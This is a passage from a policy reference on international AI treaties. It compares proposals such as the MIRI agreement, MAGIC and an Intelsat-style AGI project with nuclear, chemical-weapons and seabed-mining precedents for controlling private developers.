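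How much control a treaty transfers depends on whether officials must prove that a model is dangerous or developers must prove that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes about tests for dangerous abilities, assumes that officials will have to show danger, and suggests experiments strong enough to persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, though they admit that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions.

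The conditional treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's proposal, because the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable. Yet the UK's own institute has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe. Under the same text, a cautious institute could therefore pause almost any frontier model, while a lenient one could let nearly all of them through. The proposal gives no rule for settling a dispute between two institutes. The home country's institute might have most of the influence, since security rules may prevent foreign examiners from running the most intrusive tests.

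The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it contains no exemption for an international research laboratory. If state projects were exempt, a government could avoid the rules by moving development into a ministry, so the treaty would encourage nationalisation. Applying the same rules to state and private projects removes that incentive, provided that inspectors can enter military facilities.

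### Certifying countries

An international body could also assess governments instead of companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, an International AI Organisation would certify that a country's rules meet common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Domestically, a company would need a licence to train a model above a set threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve a company without one.

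The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines and leaves the inspection of aircraft to national officials. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer would deal with its own country's regulator and might never meet an international inspector. But if that regulator became too lenient, every AI company in the country could lose foreign customers, so careful developers would have a commercial reason to want their careless rivals supervised.

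Certification is less intrusive than the MIRI agreement because it is meant to provide a lower level of assurance. A certificate shows that a country has adequate rules and enforces them, but it cannot rule out that a company or ministry is hiding a training run. Since the plan covers civilian AI, governments would also remain free to develop military systems outside it.

### An agency backed by control over chips

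Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies, data centres and national rules. Governments would first expand their control over developers at home. Companies would start by notifying their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval before starting a run. Reports on data centres could lead to inspections, and sharing test results could lead to a power for regulators to block releases. The agency would harmonise these national systems, check that governments applied them and help other countries share in the benefits of AI.

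Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to take part by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Each government could apply the same pressure to a company by preventing it from accumulating chips. A stockpile would offer only brief protection because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield leaves training to private companies, except in a separate plan for a partnership of allied governments and companies.

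The order of events weakens the claim that treaties cause the shift. If national regulators already issue permits when the agency opens, the treaty mainly standardises a power that states have taken for their own reasons. The treaty might still make that power harder to give up. Belfield's proposed first steps built partly on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A country that needed certification to import chips would have more to lose from such a reversal. The United States, home of the leading chip designer, would face less pressure than most.

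Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such a group could raise standards among its members, but it could not assure the United States that China was complying, or assure China that the United States was. The scheme therefore shows more about what moderate control could achieve among countries that broadly trust each other than about what it could achieve between rivals.

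### How control might return to companies

The terms for relaxing or leaving an agreement determine whether companies lose control for a few years or permanently. The MIRI draft has no end date, and both the United States and China must agree to any lasting change in its limits, so either could keep the restrictions in force after the other decided they were unnecessary. MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting them include several years of success in solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a globally monitored project to develop AI.

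A country's companies would also remain restricted if it left the agreement. Its government must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send the country's covered chips and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the council approves or make them permanently unusable. A government could hardly do this without taking or destroying private property, so here the draft does require state custody or something harsher.

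Finke compares several ways of ending a limit on training. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. A condition based on progress in safety research would track the danger better, though governments might argue about how much progress was enough. If the condition were an absence of AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

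Of the ways to end the restrictions, the global project is the least favourable to companies. Finke assumes that the original limits would still bind everyone outside the project. Governments could then announce that the restrictions had served their purpose while private developers remained bound by them, and a public body would have permanently taken over frontier training.

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development. If governments could not accept them, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Under these terms a deadlock would eventually favour the companies, whereas under MIRI's terms it would preserve the ban.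 Finke also encourages developers to turn their own safety policies into possible conditions for relaxing the limits, which would give them a part in writing those conditions.

The treaty's expiry would end the international obligation but would not repeal the domestic laws governments had passed to carry it out. A regulator with staff, inspectors and a list of every large data centre could outlast the treaty unless those laws also had an end date.

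### The four proposals on the control scale

Only the MIRI agreement includes state custody, and only in its clauses on the copies of models that the Technical Body may demand, the remote control of chips, the possible purchase or taking of hardware, and withdrawal. All four proposals, at least in their mature form, would let a public authority refuse a large training run. None requires a government to buy a developer. The scores are this reference's own judgement.

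| Control right | MIRI agreement | Conditional treaty | Certification of countries | Agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding weights and chips | 2, and 3 in some clauses | 1 | 1, or 2 for trade with uncertified countries | 2 |
| Deciding what is trained | 2, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 2 | 1 at first, later 2 |
| Deciding what is released | 0 to 1: officials may test models, but no release permit | 2 in effect, through the power to pause | Depends on the agreed standards | 1 at first, later 2 |
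| Knowing what is done | 3 | 3 | At least 1, depending on the standards | 1 at first, later 3 |
| Who can refuse a large run | American or Chinese inspectors | Safety institutes, with governments enforcing the pause | National regulator | National regulator |

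## Joint international labs and the place they leave for companies

All four of those proposals would leave any frontier training they allow mainly to companies. A joint international lab would instead be a developer that several states found, own or govern together. A similar idea appeared in 1946, when the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants.

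Supporters often call such a lab a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators. The label covers plans with very different consequences for companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage describes one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, that pools the resources of many countries and companies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants an institute that European states and close partners such as Canada would ultimately control. It would still be public-private, because CFG thinks companies are best at building models quickly for the market.

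### One lab and a ban on the rest

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the most drastic version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which a single secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Countries that joined would outlaw comparable work everywhere else. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI chose for its ban two years later. Cloud providers would have to stop customers' training runs from exceeding it, and export controls would keep AI chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

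The consortium would work slowly on purpose. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for designs whose limits they could prove, and stop if they could not show that a system was safe. *Taking control* (2023) also proposes the consortium, with researchers hired from around the world. Hausenloy and colleagues envisage researchers accepting background checks, monitoring of their private lives, secrecy agreements enforced by prison terms, and a ban on similar work after they leave.

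Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on. Companies could still sell narrow systems for tasks such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud. The plan does not involve buying any existing developer. OpenAI would keep its shareholders, offices and chips, but it could no longer work on artificial general intelligence, which it was founded to develop.

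Under a plan published in 2026, an international organisation would also take over the hardware, gathering most frontier computing power into a few guarded sites, starting with the largest existing data centres. Research above a set threshold could happen only there. Governments would use the resulting models for approved purposes, and quotas would later divide computing power among countries, partly by population. The plan details how states would restrain the organisation but leaves open who would pay the chips' current owners and employ the engineers.

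The model for its executive is the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in 1951 to manage industries that had supplied their wars. The High Authority could levy charges on coal and steel companies and fine them, but it did not take over the mines, and the founding treaty expressly left the companies' ownership unchanged. The precedent therefore supports strong international regulation of private companies more than it supports transferring their equipment to an international body.

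### A lab that competes

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a plan with nearly the opposite aim. It is for "bridge powers", which have good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up with the United States and China alone. These countries would build a frontier developer together to end their dependence on American or Chinese models, and nobody else would have to stop development.

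Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for licences to use the models and a share of the intellectual property, perhaps in proportion to their contributions. The lab could begin on rented machines, but Abecassis and colleagues want it to rely as far as possible on locally owned chips in member countries. It would recruit its own researchers. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope many of them will return home.

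Companies in member countries would remain free to train what they liked, although the memo expects them to mostly adapt the shared models and sell applications. Most would probably welcome cheap access to a good model. A company such as Mistral, which trains large models in France, might not welcome a publicly funded rival. The rival would hurt Mistral commercially but would not give any official the power to block its training runs.

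Such a lab probably could not reach the frontier. According to the memo, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Five planned European sites with more than 100,000 chips each would narrow the gap, if American companies keep selling the chips. The memo also projects that a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, and cites forecasts several times higher. A lab that stayed a generation behind could still give its members a model that no foreign government could switch off, but it would do little to change who controls the most capable systems.

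In November 2025, France, Germany and the European Commission announced a similar project, the European Frontier AI initiative. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes it as a non-profit. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it would draw on public and private money and that its sponsors planned to launch it in late March 2026. No AI treaty required the initiative, so it belongs in the baseline of what governments do without one.

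### A monopoly built by buying chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an allied partnership that would start as one developer among several and might end as the only one. Belfield considers CERN a poor model for it because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. The closer comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin led the work and allied governments bought in at different levels.

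The US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would jointly order the next generation of AI chips and train a model on them. The chips would be kept in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The US government would make the final decisions, and the other partners could object or leave. The companies would contribute staff and capital and earn profits. Belfield thinks the profits are essential, since buying the companies outright would cost trillions of dollars and a government would get better work from willing partners. The partnership could serve users directly or send the model's weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country, much as a central enrichment plant ships uranium to power stations.

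If the first rounds went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield stresses that this would not require a ban on private training, because chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Outsiders could buy them a generation later, train smaller models, or build on the partnership's models. But for a company that needs those chips for a frontier run, exclusive sales would have much the same effect as a ban, and would let a competitor control who could train frontier models.

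### Intelsat and Comsat

The best-documented precedent for putting a private company inside a joint project comes from satellite communications. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built a worldwide satellite network by itself in the early 1960s. AT&T had plans for one, but it would mainly have served the profitable routes between rich countries, and the Kennedy administration wanted American satellites to reach the developing world.

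Officials disagreed about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected that approach to be faster, while the State and Justice departments wanted public ownership. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating Comsat, a company with private shareholders. Telephone companies and other carriers could buy half the stock and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. AT&T became the largest shareholder.

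In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a satellite communications network. Governments signed an agreement on Intelsat's purpose and rules. A separate operating agreement covered money and management, and each government could name a telecommunications body to sign it. Most named a state post and telephone service, but the United States named Comsat, a private company. Comsat became the largest investor in this intergovernmental project, cast the largest vote and managed the satellites.

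Comsat began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. For important decisions it needed another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans, because Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them. On certain matters, including budgets and contracts, an additional 8.5% was enough after a 60-day deadlock. Members earned a return on their investment and had free access to the technical data. Private manufacturers competed to build the satellites.

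Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, gave Comsat until 1979 to hand over management, and included a procedure for setting up separate systems, which the interim rules had excluded. Domestic satellite networks began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. In 2001 the member states turned Intelsat into a private company and kept a small intergovernmental body to oversee its public-service duties.

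Rival operators therefore won back much of the business while states still owned Intelsat. They could enter because the monopoly was loosened decades before privatisation.

### An Intelsat for AI

In January 2026 Forethought published a draft treaty that applies this model to AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three or even ten times as large as would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models. Members could allow other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model could not automate much of AI research.

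A company that won the contract would keep its staff and gain a rich customer, but the weights it produced would belong to the project. Losing bidders would keep their existing weights but need permission to train larger successors. Companies could also buy non-voting shares and collect profits.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the limit, and later members, including very large companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as which company gets the contract or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together would have just enough, with 67%. Corporate investment could strengthen US control, because companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the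 remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

The comparison with satellites fails in several respects, some of which Forethought acknowledges. AGI would have much greater military value, and even Intelsat struggled to get technical information because of American arms-export rules, while armed forces built their own satellite systems. Openness is also more dangerous with AGI, because a member with a copy of the weights would need only chips, whereas a member that learned how a satellite worked still had to build and launch one. Forethought proposes in its summary of the plan to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders if technically feasible, but the draft treaty has no such clause.

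Negotiators of a joint AI lab may also have less time. Intelsat's founders reached an interim agreement only two years after the 1962 law, but Intelsat then ran under interim rules for nearly nine years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. The first agreement came quickly partly because the Europeans could not build a rival system and had little to bargain with. The Netherlands and Taiwan host companies that the American AI industry cannot replace, which gives them reason to hold out for better terms.

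Satellite companies were also in a weaker position in 1962 than AI companies are now. The US government controlled the rockets, and nobody yet ran a commercial global satellite service, so Intelsat kept AT&T out of a business it only hoped to enter. An exclusive AI project would stop companies from continuing a business they already have, with chips they own, so they would fight it much harder.

### Exclusivity and ownership

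| Plan | Who holds the chips and weights | Who employs the researchers | May outsiders train frontier models? | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | The consortium holds its own; companies keep theirs but may not use them above the limit | The consortium | No | Member states |
| Compute-pooling plan (2026) | An international organisation controls most of them; legal ownership is open | Open | Only at the organisation's sites | Member states, through access to models and quotas |
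| Belfield's partnership | The partnership, with copies of weights for licensed bodies | Probably the partner companies | Yes at first, later only if they can get chips | Companies and member states |
| Oxford blueprint | The lab and its members | The lab | Yes | Members, and local companies through licences |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project owns the models | Contractor companies | Only with permission above 10²⁷ FLOP | Shareholders, including companies |

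States would jointly own both the MAGIC facility and the Oxford lab, but MAGIC would end frontier training at OpenAI, while the Oxford lab would have no legal effect on it. Intelsat for AGI would let companies own part of the project but would still bar any company without permission from frontier development. Private developers' loss of control therefore depends much more on whether the joint lab has a monopoly than on who owns it. A joint lab without a monopoly would be closer to the Enterprise, the international mining company that was planned under the law of the sea to operate alongside private contractors.

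A treaty can also exclude companies without creating a lab, as MIRI's ban on large training runs would. A joint lab lets somebody use the power that companies lose. Under MAGIC that would be an international staff answering to governments, and under Intelsat for AGI it would be a favoured contractor and, on most questions, the United States.

### Shared benefits, racing and concentrated power

The two main arguments for joint labs require different amounts of exclusivity, and the argument about sharing the benefits requires none. The Oxford lab could license its models to all its members. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a technology from everyone else.

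The arguments that a joint lab would slow the race between developers depend on its rivals having stopped. Finke points out that frontier companies now treat one another as competitors, and that a unified project could better balance building AI with making it safe. Forethought hopes that a monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at critical moments. If rivals kept going, a joint lab would be another competitor, and its managers would also face pressure to keep up.

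An exclusive lab among allies would end the race between their companies but might intensify their race with China. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a lab that every country could join, and imagine the United States and China championing it. Belfield considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of espionage would be too great. Belfield argues, however, that an allied project would frighten Beijing less than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack if it had to involve allies and companies.

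The main objection is that a single lab would concentrate power. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of the states that created it. Belfield replies that rising costs have already reduced the frontier to four or five technology giants and their partners, so the partnership would take the number from perhaps four to one. That reduction matters more than its size implies, because a government that distrusts the developer could no longer buy from another, and a researcher who thinks the lab is reckless could no longer resign and join a competitor.

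Other replies rely on the design of the lab. Forethought would put half the project's computing power outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding country a kill switch, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The 2026 compute plan would let roughly 30% of members shut the machines down, and would place the machines far from cities so that a government could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* deals with danger from inside and recommends specialised auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab.

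These measures would mostly protect member governments from one another and from the lab's own leaders. They would do less to protect citizens if those governments agreed to misuse the system together. The kill switches would also have to work against the country that hosts the machines, even if its engineers tried to remove them.

The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without the joint lab. Forethought counts concentration of power as a drawback of an international project when the alternative is regulated private companies, but not when the alternative is a project run by the US government alone. If the US government were about to take over frontier development anyway, a treaty that brought in eight other governments would reduce its control without reducing companies' control any further.

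## Nuclear and chemical treaties and the private plants they inspect

A single older treaty regime that left private companies in control of their plants would refute the strict claim that treaties require state custody, although governments may have left those companies in control for reasons that do not apply to AI developers. Nuclear power and industrial chemistry are the obvious places to look for one. In the nuclear case, governments first considered an arrangement without private control.

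### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, own what they produced, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and their citizens could still use research reactors, medical tracers and, to some extent, nuclear power, under licence from the Authority.

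Baruch wanted ownership because American experts did not trust inspection. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the government report behind the plan, which found "no prospect for security" in agreements that relied only on inspection and similar police methods. An inspector in a nationally owned plant has to work out whether lawful work is hiding an unlawful purpose. If only the Authority may run such plants, anyone else's plant is a violation whatever its purpose. Baruch also warned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

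The Baruch Plan would have taken control mainly from governments and little from private companies. The US Army owned the American bomb plants, and Baruch promised to interfere as little as possible with existing corporate arrangements. The plan failed because of opposition from the Soviet Union, which objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working and that no country could veto the punishment of violators.

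### Inspection instead of ownership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on which Belfield models an AI agency, opened in 1957 with much weaker powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Each plant operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The national authority sends the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors count fuel assemblies, take samples, and install cameras and seals. They look for losses large enough to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

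Japan is a good test of the strict claim because it has accepted these inspections at all its nuclear sites, and private electricity companies built and own most of its reactors. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which the utilities control, enriches uranium and has built a plant at Rokkasho to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA and the Japanese government share a laboratory on the site. The Japanese state took over one large utility, Tokyo Electric Power, in 2012. No treaty required this, and the aim was to keep the company solvent after the Fukushima disaster.

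The worst violations came from governments. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites where the IAEA was already checking declared material. Iraq's government already had custody of its nuclear plants, which made it easier to hide the work done there. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

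### From state monopoly to private fuel in the United States

Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, with no treaty in place, the US Congress created a state monopoly through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A new Atomic Energy Commission took ownership of all fissionable material and became the sole owner of the plants that produced it, except research facilities too small to supply a bomb. The Commission compensated anyone who lost property. Companies could run the government's plants under contract, as General Electric did at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. The Act also revoked patents useful only for making bomb material or weapons.

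This was level 3 on the control scale for the plants, the material and decisions about what to produce. The most complete state custody in the history of American nuclear technology therefore came from a domestic law. Congress also left room for a treaty to loosen that custody. Any part of the Act that conflicted with a later international arrangement would lose its force. The ban on sharing industrial nuclear information with other countries was partly a substitute for international control, which had not yet been agreed, and was to last until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed.

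In 1954 Congress passed an Act that let companies build and own reactors. It required licences for civilian uses and aimed to strengthen private competition (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Governing Legislation*). The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies. In 1964 President Johnson called government ownership of all such nuclear material "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised to keep the necessary controls (*Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). From mid-1973 companies had to own their reactor fuel.

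International controls grew over the same years. The IAEA opened three years after the first of these laws, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. So international control and private ownership can expand together. Congress mainly wanted a commercial power industry, though, so the treaties should not be credited with freeing the companies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required less of the United States than of Japan. As a recognised nuclear power, the United States did not have to accept inspections, but it voluntarily offered its civilian plants for IAEA inspection under an agreement that took effect in 1980.

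The US government was also slowest to give up the work closest to a bomb. Federal plants enriched the industry's uranium until the government sold the business in 1998, and the government has always kept the weapons. Private ownership spread first to reactors, which are hard to turn into weapons quickly. If AI followed this pattern, companies would keep most models and the state would control the most dangerous ones, which in AI are also the most valuable.

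### Euratom's unusual kind of ownership

Six Western European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957 and made it the legal owner of their civilian nuclear fuel. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) still makes special fissile materials (plutonium and enriched uranium) the Community's property, even when a private company produces or imports them. But states, people and companies that lawfully possess the material have an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health rules and the Community supply agency's option to buy, so an electricity company can burn fuel it does not own and keep the profits.

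A treaty could give an international body legal title to frontier model weights on the same terms. The developer would still hold the weights and decide how to use them, so this would not count as state custody on the control scale and might make little practical difference.

Euratom's inspections affect companies more than its legal ownership of the fuel does. Its inspectors check plants directly, and if a company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission can issue a warning, take away the company's nuclear material, or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company, under administration after enriched uranium left its plant for the United States unrecorded. This gave a treaty body something like custody of a private firm, but only temporarily and as a penalty for that firm's failure.

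### What happens at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to an agreement about private AI developers because the industry it inspects is largely private and existed long before the treaty. The 193 member states have given up chemical weapons, and each must also control what others do with toxic chemicals on its territory. The wording of this second obligation is close to a duty of due diligence. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026), quotes it as requiring each state to "adopt the necessary measures" to ensure that people make and use such chemicals only for permitted purposes.

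The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, described in OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but are not made commercially in large amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are used in large amounts to make plastics and other goods. The treaty also covers plants that make large quantities of other organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

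A company that makes more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used in inks and dyes and also in mustard gas, must report this to its national authority, the government office that handles the treaty. The duty to declare belongs to the state, as OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) makes clear, so the state needs a domestic law requiring the company to report. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, officials collect the figures from industry and send the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. They declare planned production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins.

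A plant that makes more than ten tonnes of thiodiglycol is open to routine inspection. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and national officials accompany the inspectors. The team tours the production line, compares the company's records with the declaration, and may take samples. It can stay for up to four days. Plants that make ordinary organic chemicals get five days' notice and normally a one-day visit. In the United States, a company can refuse to let the team in until officials obtain a warrant.

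The company's trade secrets might include the catalyst it uses, its customers' names or the temperature of a reaction. The host may protect such secrets as long as it demonstrates compliance. Negotiators wrote the treaty's fullest rules on this, called "managed access", for inspections at short notice. Under these rules, staff may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. They may also ask the inspectors to pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host blocks access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

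After the visit, the inspectors write a report and the factory keeps operating. The company still owns the plant and chooses its products, so ownership is at level 0. Most production is at level 1 because the company only has to report it, but Schedule 1 production needs government approval, which puts it at level 2. The treaty reaches level 3 for knowledge because inspectors gather some facts themselves.

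### How often inspectors come

At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 5,502 declared industrial facilities on record, and 5,072 facilities in 80 countries were open to inspection (OPCW 2025). It carried out 200 industry inspections that year.

| Type of facility | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
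| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

A typical plant manager could therefore spend a whole career without meeting an inspector. Before the pandemic, the OPCW did 241 industry inspections a year, and it hopes to return to that number in 2027. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), it completed 200 in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, but travel costs and poor security might prevent it from finishing them.

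The paperwork is also imperfect. In 108 of the 2024 inspections, the OPCW recommended that the declaration include more information. For 2023, states declared 807 international transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of these had discrepancies. By the OPCW's count, only 131 of the 193 member states had reported laws covering all the basic measures by early 2026. This level of checking may be enough when the danger is that a few of several thousand factories drift into illegal work, but it would be far too loose for a treaty meant to catch a single forbidden training run.

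States do have a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state at short notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. Scher borrows the idea for finding secret data centres. But no state had requested a challenge inspection by late 2025, according to the OPCW, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

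As with Iraq, a government committed the gravest known breach, so more state control over the country's industry would not have helped. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to destroy. But it hid the rest of its programme, and its armed forces kept using chemical weapons. Since the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW has reported that more than 100 locations may have been part of that programme.

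### What the chemical industry wanted

Chemical companies helped shape the rules that now apply to them. In September 1989, governments and industry representatives from dozens of countries met in Canberra to discuss the draft Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies let officials carry out trial inspections at working plants. From these, negotiators learned what an inspector needed to see and what a company could reasonably hide. British officials tested managed access in practice inspections at their own sites.

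The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, backed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also feared losing sales if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that don't join. The association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

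Industry can also help stop a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them, arguing that their visits would endanger biotechnology companies' secrets without catching cheats. Frontier AI developers are probably better placed than either industry to influence a treaty, since governments depend on them for much of the technical knowledge inspectors would need.

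### Why AI may be harder

Nuclear weapons stayed with governments. The chemical treaty outlawed chemical weapons, and by July 2023 states had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. Neither treaty therefore had to let a private company keep a weapon. Inspectors visit private plants to check that nobody is turning ordinary materials into weapons. A comparable AI treaty would let companies keep their safer models, while governments held or destroyed any model that was dangerous in itself.

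Chemical companies also had little to lose from a ban on nerve gas, which they did not sell to the public. A cap on training would stop AI developers from making the product their investors are paying for. Scher notes that the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. He guesses that the AI industry is roughly 30 times larger. The protocol is still a counterexample, because it ended a profitable business without any government taking over the companies. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes. Under a training cap, a developer could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no obvious substitute for a more capable one.

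The hardest difference is that a frontier model is both the product and the hazard. A chemical inspector can check that a factory is not making sarin without learning how it makes ink, but the same abilities that help a model find and fix software flaws also help it attack software. Uranium enrichment is the nearest parallel, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb. States have kept tighter control of enrichment. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, one of the world's largest enrichment companies, though German utilities own the rest and Japan has left enrichment to its power companies.

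Nuclear inspectors can also check for missing uranium by weighing what a plant has left, whereas a developer's files look the same after a thief has copied them. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company that worked for Urenco and carried them to Pakistan, which then needed about a decade to build the machines and enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could be running the model on rented chips within days.

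## Deep seabed mining: private contractors, sponsoring states and an international company

Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, inspectors check what companies do with plants they already own. Governments planned a more ambitious system for the deep seabed, in which private firms, states and an international company would all mine and one organisation would decide who could start. The rules are in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was completed in 1982 and came into force in 1994.

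Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the seabed several kilometres down and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The zone is part of what the Convention calls "the Area", seabed that no country owns and that the Convention treats as the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority controls mining in the Area on humanity's behalf, and every state that joins the Convention is a member of the Authority.

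### How a company gets a contract

A private company first needs a sponsoring state. It must have that state's nationality, and if another country or its citizens effectively control the company, that country must sponsor it too. A government may refuse to sponsor a company, but if it agrees, it signs a certificate accepting responsibility for the company under the Convention.

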